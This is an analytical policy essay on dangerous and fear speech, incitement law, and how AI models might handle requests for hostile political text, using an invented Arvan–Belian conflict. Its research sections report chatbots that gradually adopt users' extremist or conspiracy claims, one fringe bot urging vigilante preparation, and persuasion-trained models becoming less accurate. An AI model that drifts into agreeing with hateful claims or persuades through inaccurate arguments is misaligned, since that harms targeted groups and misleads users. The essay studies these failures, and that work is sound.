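Existing hate speech tools did badly on fear speech because it contains few insults. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and averaged it across harmful and harmless texts. A perfect score is 1. A list of Indian hate terms scored 0.53 and an existing hate speech model scored 0.49. The best model the researchers trained on their own data scored 0.71, but only 51% of the messages it flagged were fear speech.

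The team then examined 200 of the model's mistakes and found two common patterns. In some cases, the model relied on irrelevant words, including function words in Hindi and English. In others, it detected that a message was about Muslims but did not detect the fear. The annotators also found the task hard. Their agreement was only 0.36, where 1 would be perfect.

Saha, Garimella and colleagues (2023) studied Gab, a lightly moderated American platform, in *On the rise of fear speech in online social media*. Annotators labelled about 10,000 posts, about 1,800 of them as fear speech and 4,000 as hate speech, with an agreement score of 0.34. Perspective, a widely used tool for measuring toxic language, gave fear speech an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.47 for harmless posts and 0.69 for hate speech. A platform that removes only toxic posts would therefore leave most fear speech in place.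 The team's own classifier reached an F1 of 0.63.

The Gab study also suggests that fear speech appeals to people who are put off by hate speech. The researchers looked at 179 active users who posted neither but followed people who posted a lot of each. These users saw slightly less fear speech than hate speech but reposted the fear speech about four times as often. In a separate test, paid judges compared 100 pairs of posts and found the fear speech more believable in 69. This is not very surprising, because many hateful posts are plain insults that contain little anyone could believe or disbelieve.

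The same study shows how easily a classifier can mistake news for fear speech. Saha and colleagues ran their classifier on posts from white supremacist Facebook pages, and one of their examples of fear speech says only that data show rising numbers of illegal migrants trying to arrive by water. The post's source is a good reason for suspicion, but a newspaper could print the same sentence, and a model given only the sentence can't distinguish the post from the news report.

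Greipl et al. (2024) classified between 21% and 34% of Telegram messages from radical and extremist actors as fear speech, and found that the proportion rose with how often the actors posted. Such a high proportion could help a company investigate accounts it already suspects, but it doesn't show how many ordinary users post similar messages.

In *A Community-Centric Perspective for Characterizing and Detecting Anti-Asian Violence-Provoking Speech* (2024), Verma, Grover and colleagues tried to identify a narrower category, speech that could lead to violence against Asian people. They adapted the Dangerous Speech Project's guide into written instructions covering threats, collective guilt, predictions of violence and praise for those who commit it. The instructions exclude news reports, people's accounts of what they experienced or witnessed, and attacks on governments rather than members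 of the public. A policy writer could usefully copy these exclusions.

The team selected 1,000 tweets about Covid-19 that seemed likely to provoke violence, and 120 people of Asian background in the United States and Canada labelled them. Their agreement was 0.66, far higher than in the fear speech studies. The clearer instructions and the annotators' experience may have raised agreement, but the tweets were probably also easier to label, because the researchers had found them by searching for anti-Asian terms, most of them slurs. Those searches would rarely have found a politely worded threat claim.

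Even so, the best classifier scored only 0.69 for violence-provoking speech, compared with 0.89 for hate speech. It was right about 87% of the time, while a program that never flagged anything would have been right about 89% of the time. The main difficulty was separating violence-provoking tweets from those that were only hateful, which had similar levels of swearing and negative emotion. For example, the classifier flagged both a tweet that blamed Asians for disease and lost jobs and said they had to pay, and one that blamed the virus for the lost jobs and said the borders should have closed sooner. The annotators had considered only the first violence-provoking.

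These studies used models much weaker than today's, but general-purpose models from 2023 and 2024 did not solve the problem either. *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on six propaganda techniques in news articles. None of them matched the best specialized classifier, although GPT-4 beat another specialized classifier at finding appeals to fear.

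In their 2026 study of American election posts, Gerard and colleagues measured threat claims separately. Their model detected 93% of the threat claims in its test set, and 72% of the posts it flagged did contain one. They also compared theories of how hostility is organized. Two links, from "us and them" language to threat and from threat to calls for action, captured 74% of the predictive information in all the links among six kinds of rhetoric. Two links through dehumanization instead of threat captured 14%.

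This fits the idea that threat gives people a reason to act. However, a single language model applied all the labels, and if it tends to label any post that demands deportation as a threat claim, the link will look stronger than it is. Unexpectedly, in running stories that contained both a threat claim and a call for action, the threat claim came first only about 40% of the time. People often seem to demand action first and justify it later, so a company can't rely on threat claims as an early warning.

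None of these datasets separates true threat claims from false ones, so a classifier trained on them can learn to recognize frightening messages about a group but not to judge whether the danger is real. Today's models interpret text far better and would avoid many of the errors Saha's team found, but they still lack information about who is hiding in the hills above an Arvan village.

### Four messages from the valley

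A reviewer can judge a threat claim by asking who the writer says is dangerous, what supports the claim, what the writer wants the audience to do, and whether the writer threatens people who refuse. In the following cases, Arvans and Belians are fighting each other, and each message is meant for the public.

| Message | Who is blamed | Support | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Belian nurse reports that a named Arvan militia is listing Belian families at the mill, and asks them to leave and observers to come | One armed group | She saw the list yesterday | Escape and protection | Threat claim, but a warning |
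| An Arvan preacher announces that Belians will kill every Arvan on the feast day, and that Arvans must act before then | All Belians | An unnamed friend | Attack first | Accusation in a mirror, serious |
| Arvan parents report that Belian men followed three girls home, and demand police patrols and a night curfew for all Belian men | First a few men, then all Belian men | The girls' accounts | Policing and discrimination | Asserted attack on girls, moderate |
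| A poster names five Arvan bakers who "serve both banks of the river", and says the village will deal with traitors | The bakers | Their customers are no secret | Unstated punishment | Questioning loyalty, serious |

The preacher's message would be dangerous even if a few Belians were planning an attack, because he blames every Belian and urges his listeners to strike first. If he instead named the plotters and asked families to stay indoors while the police investigated, his message would be a warning like the nurse's. Her message would become dangerous if she asked Belians to burn the homes of Arvans near the mill, even though what she said about the list would still be true.

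The parents' message is the hardest to classify. Their fear may be well founded, and the request for patrols is reasonable. The curfew punishes thousands of men for what a few did, but the definition of dangerous speech covers only bodily violence. A model could help the parents write to the police about the men who followed the girls without extending the accusation to all Belian men.

An automated system would be most likely to miss the poster. It doesn't mention Belians, makes no claim about an attack and may be accurate in every detail. A reviewer has to know that Belians live on the other bank to see why the bakers are in danger.

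## Choosing a threshold from the law on incitement

The dangerous speech framework has no cut-off, so a policy writer might look for one in the law on incitement. Courts have argued for decades about where to put it, and there is no single legal threshold. Four well-known thresholds differ over how soon violence has to be likely, whether other harms count, and how plainly the speaker has to call for the harm.

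### Imminent violence: Brandenburg v. Ohio

The strictest threshold comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had invited a television reporter to a rally, and the film showed twelve hooded figures, some armed, around a burning cross. The leader said that if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court went on suppressing white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

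The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a state may not punish people for advocating force unless their advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. A prosecutor therefore has to show intent, imminence and likelihood.

The justices also repeated an earlier distinction between teaching that violence is morally necessary and "preparing a group for violent action and steeling it to such action". The second phrase comes close to describing dangerous speech. But preparing an audience usually takes months or years, so the imminence requirement leaves most of that preparation unpunished.

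### Hatred and hostility: Article 20(2) and the Rabat test

Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty from 1966, requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. This covers far more speech than Brandenburg, since speech can fall under it without urging anyone to use force. The United States ratified the treaty with a reservation that protects its own rules on free speech.

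Article 20(2) is also narrower than the idea of dangerous speech in some ways. It covers only national, racial and religious hatred, so a campaign against journalists falls outside it. Because it requires hatred, it also may not cover the many Arvans who repeat the rumour about weapons in the prayer house only out of fear.

"Hostility" is a vague word to put in a law. In 2011 and 2012, the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) brought together 45 experts to work out how states should apply the article, and they adopted a plan of action in Rabat, Morocco. The plan, printed in OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013), describes two opposite failures. Many states did not prosecute real incitement, and many used vague incitement laws to persecute minorities. The experts proposed that courts consider six factors before treating a statement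 as a crime:

- Context: the social and political situation when the speaker made the statement.
- Speaker: the person's standing with the audience.
- Intent: whether the speaker meant to incite. Negligence and recklessness are not enough.
- Content and form: how provocative and direct the statement was, and what kind of argument it used.
- Extent: how public it was, how many people it reached and how often, and whether they had the means to act.
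- Likelihood, including imminence: whether there was a reasonable probability that the speech would lead fairly directly to action against the group.

According to Faith4Rights (2022), a one-page summary of the test, a statement has to satisfy all six parts to be a criminal offence. If a company borrows the list and its reviewers add up points, they could let vicious content make up for a tiny audience, which a court applying the test strictly could not do. The UN's refugee agency (UNHCR) does use the factors to grade severity in its *Hate speech severity assessment*, but only for a preliminary assessment, and it warns that the assessor needs a deep understanding of the local language, culture and politics.

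The experts also recommended that states separate expression into three levels. Some is criminal, some justifies only a civil suit or an administrative penalty, and some is lawful but still raises concerns about tolerance and civility. They wanted criminal penalties to be a last resort.

### Direct and public incitement to genocide

The 1948 Genocide Convention makes it a crime to incite genocide directly and publicly. The speaker must intend both to incite others and to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, at least in part. The countries that drafted the convention rejected broader Soviet proposals to ban propaganda that stirs up hatred or aims to provoke genocide. They also voted down, by 27 to 16, an American proposal to leave incitement out.

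The leading interpretation comes from the Media Case, in which the Rwanda tribunal (ICTR) tried two founders of RTLM, Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, and the editor of *Kangura*, Hassan Ngeze. The trial judges convicted all three in 2003. Four years later, in *Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze v. The Prosecutor*, the appeal judges upheld only part of that decision.

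The judges at the Rwanda tribunal confirmed that a prosecutor doesn't have to prove that any violence followed. Incitement to genocide is an inchoate crime, which means the law punishes it as a step towards another crime even if nobody commits that other crime. Many of the countries that drafted the Genocide Convention wanted to stop genocides before they began, and a law that applied only after the killing couldn't do that. A judge can therefore convict a broadcaster at the radio station RTLM of incitement without deciding how many people the station moved to kill. The tribunal treats instigation differently, because a person is guilty of instigating genocide only if their words substantially contributed to it.

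The appeal judges also disagreed with the trial judges about when incitement ends. The trial judges had treated it as continuing until the genocide was complete, which let them count broadcasts from 1993 even though the tribunal could convict people only for acts in 1994. The appeal judges held that the crime is complete as soon as someone utters or publishes the words. Earlier broadcasts could still help show how listeners understood later ones. The judges added that nobody could be guilty because of a station's "programming" in general, so a court has to identify the particular broadcasts that were incitement.

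The judges rejected the defendants' argument that only an explicit call for extermination could be "direct". Whether words are direct depends on what they meant to their intended audience, in that language and at that time, even if outsiders would find them ambiguous. But judges must acquit if the words are still ambiguous in that context.

Inkotanyi was a name for the Tutsi rebels, but RTLM sometimes used it for all Tutsi. On 16 March 1994, a presenter said that listeners were ready to take up "any weapon, spears, bows" against the Inkotanyi. The appeal judges thought she might have meant only the rebels, so they did not count the broadcast as incitement. On 4 June, another presenter called for the extermination of the Inkotanyi and described them by physical features that Rwandans associated with Tutsi. The judges held that this was a direct call to kill Tutsi.

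The judges examined eleven broadcasts from between 1 January and 6 April 1994 and found that none was proven to be incitement to genocide. They thought several had "perhaps" been implicit calls for violence or murder, including one that named people at a supposed rebel meeting in a hotel, but that possibility was not enough for a conviction.

According to the ICTR's *Summary of Judgement* (2007), the appeal judges reversed Nahimana's conviction for genocide and upheld his conviction for incitement only because he had failed to prevent or punish what RTLM's staff broadcast. JusticeInfo's *ICTR/Weekly Summary* (2007) reported that his sentence fell from life to 30 years. The Open Society Justice Initiative, which had intervened in the appeal, maintains in *The Prosecutor v. Nahimana et al* that the trial judges had confused hate speech with international crimes. The appeal judges found no such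 confusion, but they made the distinction clearer by holding that hate speech alone, however extreme, is not incitement to genocide.

### Benesch and Gordon

Benesch's test for courts requires only a reasonable possibility of genocide, which is a lower standard than the "reasonable probability" in the Rabat test. Other writers sometimes call hers a test of "reasonably probable consequences", which overstates what it requires.

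Gregory Gordon, a law professor who had worked on the Media Case for the tribunal's prosecutor, was among her critics. In *Defining Incitement to Genocide* (2008), he praised her article but objected that her test didn't fit an inchoate crime. He feared that if prosecutors had to show that genocide was a possible result, judges might begin to require proof that the speech had caused one.

Benesch replied on Opinio Juris that her test does the opposite, because it directs judges to the moment of the speech rather than to what happened later. She also said she hadn't meant that the seventeen months between Mugesera's speech and the genocide ruled out incitement. Her point was that some delay would be too long, so she thought it more logical to ask what was possible when he spoke.

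She is right in principle. The law punishes drunk drivers for creating a risk, whether or not they crash. In practice, though, judges who know that a genocide followed will find it hard to believe that one once seemed unlikely. The appeal judges in the Media Case allowed the genocide itself as evidence of a speaker's intent, provided there was other evidence too. Benesch acknowledged in another Opinio Juris reply that she couldn't yet explain how her test compared with other criminal law tests of probable consequences. She later revised the test.

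In his 2017 book *Atrocity Speech Law*, Gordon argued that the law should cover more speech. He proposed making it a crime to incite war crimes and crimes against humanity, even if nobody commits those crimes. He also proposed dropping the requirement that incitement to genocide be public, because private incitement can be just as lethal. Since most inciters avoid direct commands, he recommended that judges adopt a glossary of incitement techniques, including dehumanization and accusation in a mirror.

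Gordon's point about private incitement matters for a model policy because a user may want a message for a dozen armed friends rather than a radio audience. It would also be strange for a company to refuse to help incite genocide but agree to help incite a smaller massacre. But a glossary of techniques, like any list of hallmarks, will match many harmless texts. Benesch's question about what the speech could realistically lead to helps identify them.

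### One leaflet under four thresholds

Suppose an Arvan shopkeeper hands out 200 leaflets at the valley's market, two weeks after a killing. The leaflet calls Belians weeds and accuses them of storing weapons. It adds that if the council hasn't removed the Belians by the harvest, a month away, Arvans may have to clear the east bank themselves. Nobody attacks any Belians afterwards.

| Threshold | Probable result | Main reason | What could change the result |
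|---|---|---|---|
| Brandenburg | Lawful | The threat is conditional and a month away | He reads it to an armed crowd outside the prayer house |
| Article 20(2) | The state should prohibit it | It promotes ethnic hatred and urges people to drive Belians out | It criticizes Belian leaders' policies rather than Belians |
| Rabat test | Not a crime, though perhaps grounds for a civil or administrative penalty | He has little influence and few readers | The valley's most popular preacher reads it on the radio every night |
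| Incitement to genocide | Not proven | "Clear" could mean expel rather than kill | Witnesses show that Arvans used the same phrase for killing in an earlier massacre |

The leaflet is dangerous speech by any reasonable reading of the framework, because it contains two hallmarks and reaches a frightened audience. Of the legal tests, only Article 20(2) clearly covers it. Three of the changes that would alter these results concern who reads the leaflet out, who hears it, and what its words already mean in the valley, rather than its text. A model asked to draft the leaflet will often have no information about these.

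The absence of an attack doesn't decide the case under any of the four, but the conditional wording matters under Brandenburg. The editor's note in an annotated *Brandenburg v. Ohio* attributes the Klan leader's victory partly to his saying that revenge "might have to be taken", which fell short of an immediate call for violence. A condition protects a speaker less against a charge of inciting genocide. In the Media Case, the appeal judges found that some of *Kangura*'s articles from 1994 were incitement, and one article they examined threatened extermination only if the rebels attacked again.

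### Should a company adopt a legal threshold?

A company that adopts a legal threshold gets a rule that others wrote and judges have tested on real cases. It also limits its own power over what people can write. In OHCHR's *Threshold test on hate speech now available in 32 languages*, a UN official recommends the Rabat test to social media companies as a framework for deciding when a post should be restricted.

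History also gives reasons to distrust lower thresholds. In his Brandenburg concurrence, Justice William O. Douglas reviewed the cases in which American courts had jailed opponents of the First World War and teachers of Marxism for creating a "clear and present danger". He concluded that the threats had been "often loud but always puny", and that nervous judges had made them seem serious. Companies have more reason to be nervous than judges do, because a newspaper may report that a model wrote a vicious leaflet but will rarely report that it refused to help a Belian councillor write an angry speech.

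Legal thresholds are high because the penalties are severe, and a judge who misreads a leaflet may send an innocent person to prison. If a model misreads a request, the user loses some help with writing but can still write the leaflet himself. The appeal judges in the Media Case were right not to convict anyone for broadcasts that may have been calls for murder, but a company can decline to write such a broadcast without proof beyond reasonable doubt.

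Some legal elements also make little sense when a user asks a model to draft text. A user who wants a leaflet still has to print it and hand it out, so violence is hardly ever imminent when the model receives the request. A company that applied Brandenburg's imminence requirement literally would let its model write nearly anything. Intent is almost as difficult to apply, because the Rabat test excludes recklessness, and a model can rarely tell a reckless user from one who wants people to die.

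Human rights law allows some restrictions on speech below the threshold of incitement. According to UN guidance quoted by the Carter Center, states may limit certain kinds of hate speech if the limit is set out in law, serves a legitimate aim such as protecting the rights of others, and is necessary and proportionate. A company can hold itself to the same conditions by publishing a clear rule, naming the harm it wants to prevent, and choosing the mildest response that works. For the shopkeeper, the mildest response might be an offer to help him write to the council about the killing.

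The strongest argument against a lower threshold is that AI users have fewer procedural protections than criminal defendants. Nahimana had lawyers, a public trial and an appeal, and the judges who reversed part of his conviction published their reasons. When a model refuses a request, the user usually gets a sentence or two of explanation and has no independent body to complain to. The same mistake may also affect everyone who makes a similar request, in every country at once. Although one wrong refusal does little harm, a wrong rule can make a whole subject hard to write about, especially if several companies copy it.

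On balance, a company should set a lower threshold than the criminal law for refusing to write something, and a higher one, closer to the Rabat test, for closing an account. A refusal should depend on whether the text, as its likely audience would understand it, encourages or justifies violence against a group. It shouldn't require imminence or proof of intent. This test is also narrower than Article 20(2), because it leaves out incitement to discrimination or hostility that doesn't involve violence. A company may want to restrict those too, but should do so under its hate speech rules, where it can give its reasons separately.

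### Liability for what a model writes

A person who publishes an inciting leaflet is responsible for it, even if a model wrote it. A model cannot be a defendant, and a company is unlikely to be guilty of incitement because of a single answer, since its staff normally don't know about the request or intend any violence. The rule under which Nahimana was convicted for failing to control his staff does not cover companies that fail to control their models, because it applies only to superiors whose human subordinates commit crimes.

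Civil liability for a model's output was still unsettled in 2026. In the United States, Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. It covers information that someone else has provided, and it is unclear how far this includes text that a company's own model writes. It is also unclear whether a model's output counts as speech under the First Amendment. If it does, a company sued by victims of an attack could argue that Brandenburg protects the text. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide declined, at an early stage of the case, to rule that a chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case did not resolve the question.

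Victims of an attack would also have to prove that the text contributed to it. That could be difficult, since researchers with decades of data still disagree about how much RTLM contributed to the Rwandan genocide. A company that considers only its chances of losing in court might therefore conclude that it can safely write the shopkeeper's leaflet, while one that fears the cost of any lawsuit might refuse to discuss Belians at all.

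## Judging a request when speaker, audience and medium are unknown

To judge how a text's likely audience would understand it, a model needs some information about that audience. Usually it has only the user's request, perhaps with instructions from the business that runs the service and a record of earlier conversations. It can still make reasonable guesses about the speaker, audience, context and medium, but some guesses are much more reliable than others, and some require information that a company should be reluctant to collect.

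### What a model can infer

The medium is usually easier to infer than the speaker or audience, because the requested format indicates it. A user who asks for a two-minute radio script or thirty short posts is probably planning to publish, while one who asks why an old speech was effective probably isn't. The Dangerous Speech Project contrasts a dinner-table conversation with a post on a public page that has many followers. A model can often infer which of these a text is meant for, though a user could still publish an answer that seemed meant for private use.

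Users often say who will speak, but they can easily lie. The operator, the business that built a product on the model, can provide better evidence. If its instructions describe a homework service for schools, the AI company can check this and hold the operator to a contract, which it can't do with a stranger who claims to be a teacher. Even when the user is honest, someone else may make the text dangerous. The Project calls people who spread or distort someone else's content "second speakers". In 2017, Indian WhatsApp users shared a clip of a child being kidnapped. It came from a Pakistani charity's film about child safety, but someone had cut the ending, in which the child returns safely. Mobs killed 33 people in India over rumours of child kidnapping between January 2017 and July 2018.

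The audience is harder to infer. A request for a text in Arvan suggests Arvan readers, but they may live in the valley or have emigrated thirty years ago. The Project advises analysts to predict a message's effect on the people most likely to commit violence. That works for an analyst who knows the audience, but a model that assumed the worst possible reader would refuse almost any angry text, because someone dangerous could read it. It makes more sense for the model to consider the ordinary readers of whatever channel the user mentions, and to be more cautious if the conversation shows that those readers are armed, grieving or already gathering.

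To learn the context, a model can search the news. This intrudes little on the user's privacy and may reveal that someone was killed in the valley yesterday. However, early reports are often wrong, and small places and languages get little coverage. A user's internet address gives a rough location, but it can be misleading, and the audience may be somewhere else, as when an Arvan in Toronto writes to cousins at home.

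Account history can help with all four elements, but using it intrudes most on privacy. It could show that a user has requested Arvan campaign material every day for a month, but it could also make a Belian journalist who collects Arvan propaganda look like someone absorbed in it. To interpret the history, a company might guess users' ethnicity or religion, and if the valley's government persecutes Belians, a list of probable Belians would endanger the people on it. A company can limit this risk by having the model rely on the current conversation, and by examining earlier ones only when there is already strong evidence of a serious violation.

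### The same paragraph for a lesson, a rally and no stated purpose

Suppose three users ask for the same paragraph, which describes Belians as an infestation and warns that they will attack before the harvest.

The first says she is a teacher preparing a lesson on the broadcasts that preceded an earlier massacre. She mentions her pupils' age and wants questions for them to discuss. These details fit her stated purpose, though they don't prove it. Short, labelled quotations from the real broadcasts, with an explanation of how each one worked, would serve her pupils better than new propaganda and would be harder to reuse if she were lying.

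Another user wants the paragraph for a party rally tonight, two days after a Belian killed an Arvan boy. The model has evidence about all four elements, and each makes the text more dangerous. The user is speaking for a party to a grieving crowd that can act as soon as the speech ends. The model should decline to write the paragraph but can help with a speech that mourns the boy and demands an arrest.

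The third user gives no purpose and may be a novelist, a student, someone testing the model or a propagandist. Suppose 1,000 people send the same request and ten intend to publish the result. Most of the other 990 could use an explanation of such propaganda instead, or could say what they need if the model asked. Declining to write a finished paragraph therefore does them little harm, and it denies the ten a ready-made text.

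If the paragraph had instead said that Belian migration was putting pressure on the valley's schools, the model should write it, even without a stated purpose. Missing context matters most when the content is severe. A model that assumed every unexplained request was for a rally speech would refuse a lot of ordinary political writing, but assuming they were all for history lessons would mean helping anyone who hid their plan to use the text at a rally.

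### Generation compared with broadcasting

A chatbot's answer normally reaches one person, whereas RTLM's broadcasts reached an audience as soon as the presenters spoke. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt argue in The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024) that this difference should make companies more permissive. They apply the Rabat test to chatbots and conclude that the extent of dissemination and the likelihood of harm both "seem more remote" than on social media, because generally only people who ask for the content receive it. They therefore think most limits on hate speech, if any are needed, should apply to the systems that publish it. Their summary of the paper is more cautious and describes only dissemination as less worrying.

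Their argument is convincing when the answer stays private. It is weaker when the user is preparing to publish, because the AI company may be the only one with a chance to intervene. No one moderates printed leaflets, and an encrypted messaging service can't read its users' messages.

Generation also makes it much easier to produce many different texts. An Arvan organizer who once needed ten volunteers to write 500 messages can now generate them in an evening. If the messages all differ, a platform will find it harder to detect them by looking for copies, and readers may think hundreds of neighbours independently reached the same view of Belians. This could change what readers believe other people approve of, even if no single message is persuasive.

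The organizer can also ask for separate versions for farmers, mothers and young men, but the research on whether tailoring helps is mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarizes studies showing that messages matched to someone's personality or values can work better than generic ones, and other large studies that found little advantage over a strong generic message. For now, a company has better reason to worry about the volume of messages than about tailoring.

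However, producing more messages doesn't guarantee more readers. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that, once the cost of getting people to engage is included, persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional campaigning. The chatbot is cheaper, but not dramatically. An organizer with 500 messages and no followers is still less dangerous than a popular local preacher with one message. The ability to produce messages at scale therefore justifies caution about requests for many versions of a hostile text, especially from someone who can distribute them, but it doesn't justify treating every private answer as a broadcast.

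### How persuasive language models are

Several large experiments have found that models can change people's minds in conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 participants. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts increased persuasiveness by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

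Models can now also persuade people better than experts can. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which elite debaters moved people's views on British policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models moved them 4.6 points further. The models wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers restricted a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against AI. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. The effect fell from 12.9 points immediately afterwards to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

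Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with a real campaign video. Conversations with the chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the video. But the video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote about 600 words over seven turns, so part of their advantage may come from having more time.

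The experiments closest to threat claims concern conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points out of 100 when arguing for it and lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against it. The ordinary version promoted the theories just as readily and about as effectively. Instructing it to use only accurate arguments cut the increase to 4.6 points, and a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote the theories. When a model later corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start.

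A rule requiring accuracy would probably make a model much less useful to someone inventing a plot by Belians. It would do less to prevent a text that accurately reports one Belian's crime and then blames every Belian for it.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that short conversations made people more likely to sign a real petition, by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the effect on action was mostly among people who did. The effect on action resembles the dangerous speech framework's idea of a susceptible audience, and the finding that Nazi radio increased denunciations most where antisemitism was already strong. But this pattern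 comes from an exploratory analysis, and signing a petition is quick and harmless.

None of these experiments tested whether a model can make people condone violence against a group, and researchers could hardly run one that did. Most of them also measured conversations with paid participants, so they are weak evidence about leaflets, which lack the model's long, rapid replies. They are more relevant to an operator who wants a chatbot to discuss Belians with thousands of Arvan voters. A company should treat that request as more serious than a request for one leaflet, because the model would be both the speaker and the medium. Its influence would also depend on trust. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a short warning that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%.

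### When the user is the susceptible audience

Text can sometimes do harm without leaving the chat. The Dangerous Speech Project treats some lone attackers as an audience of one person. Its example is Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people in Oklahoma in 1995, partly under the influence of a racist novel. The Council of Europe describes generative AI as fragmenting the distribution of information into content for an "audience of one". In a chat, the user can also ask the model to continue.

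*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) tested how ten chatbots respond to such users. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, published it that July. Analysts played users who were curious about extremist ideas, already believed them or wanted to act on them. The ten-prompt conversations covered antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Two analysts scored every response from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical), giving 180 scored responses per chatbot.

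| Chatbot | Type | Average risk | Responses scored 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | General | 1.1 | 0 |
| Grok | General | 1.3 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | General | 1.4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | General | 1.4 | 2 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| LLaMA (Meta AI) | General | 1.8 | 3 |
| Gemini | General | 1.9 | 14 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Arya (Gab) | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |

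About one response in 30 was high risk among the nine chatbots other than Arya, which belongs to the platform Gab. The average score of these nine rose from 1.6 at the first prompt to 2.1 at the tenth. Nomi, which simulates a friend or partner, sometimes began by rejecting an extremist claim and ended by adopting it. The chatbots did not become more careful when the simulated user moved from curiosity to planning harmful action. Only Claude consistently calmed the conversation down.

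Some of these differences may come from the test. The analysts set up the companions to be "edgy" and "unafraid to speak the truth", which probably made them worse. They also pressed harder wherever a chatbot showed a weakness, so later prompts may have been more difficult. Because the users were actors, the study can't show whether anyone's beliefs would have changed.

Dukić and colleagues report that no chatbot encouraged violence and that the chatbots argued against it in almost all cases. That is hard to reconcile with their labelling 29 responses, 26 of them from Arya, as encouraging users to prepare for warfare or form vigilante groups. The most common problem in the high-risk responses was agreement with a conspiracy theory. Even if those 29 responses count as calls to violence, a filter that detects only such calls would miss most of the responses that worried them.

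A policy therefore has to consider the direction of a whole conversation. Suppose an Arvan teenager asks why Belians own the best land, then whether they stole it, and eventually whether they deserve to lose their homes. He never asks for a leaflet, and each question has a reasonable answer. But if the model agrees a little more each time, it can end up telling him what the preacher would have told the crowd. The model should keep answering him, take his grievance seriously and dispute the claim that all Belians are to blame.

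Refusing to talk to a user who may be planning an attack may not make anyone safer. Months before the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, OpenAI blocked the attacker's ChatGPT account for furthering violent activities but did not tell the police. Dukić and colleagues argue that the ban left the attacker free to use other models and that a better response might have dissuaded the attacker, though nobody can know whether it would have. The case shows that a company needs a procedure for the rare account that suggests a real attack, separate from its rules on what a model may write.

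In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice describe a benchmark that should make such tests easier to repeat. Their organizations, Digital Public Square and the Christchurch Call Foundation, are building it because few existing tests cover long conversations or how people come to support violence. They base the scenarios on public evidence about extremists, and a panel, including people who help others leave violent movements, checks whether the scenarios are realistic. A simulated user then talks to the chatbot, and judges score the whole conversation. The team plans to compare AI judges' scores with human experts' scores, and promised results later in 2026. The benchmark would be most useful to a policy writer if it also included harmless users with similar questions, since a chatbot that lectured or refused everyone could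 otherwise score well.

### Raising caution for a particular place and time

A company can learn that a country is about to hold a tense election or that riots have begun, even though it can't learn much about each user's audience. The same threat claim is more dangerous at such times, which makes a good case for temporary measures.

Refusing all requests about the groups involved would be a poor measure. Suppose that in a quiet week 1,000 people ask a model about Belians, and two of them want to incite violence. During a riot, 50,000 people ask, and 200 of them do. There are a hundred times as many dangerous requests, but 99.6% of the users are still harmless, and many of them are frightened and trying to find out what is happening.

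Changing how the model handles doubtful cases would be better. During the riot, it could check the news before discussing a reported attack, ask more often whom a text is for, and treat an ambiguous phrase about clearing the east bank as a likely threat. It could also correct rumours. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model used evidence to argue against conspiracy theories about an assassination attempt. To do this in the valley, a model would first need reliable information about whether there are weapons in the prayer house. If no such information is available, it should say so.

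These measures should apply to requests about the valley, wherever the user is. They would then cover the Arvan in Toronto, and the company would not have to track people's locations.

Governments shouldn't decide when such measures begin, because they are often a party to the conflict. An Arvan governor facing an election would have a strong incentive to describe Belian protests as a threat to public order. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that several widely used models were already significantly less likely to criticize governments that restrict free expression, whether or not their developers intended this. Special rules for a country could make this worse if its officials helped write them.

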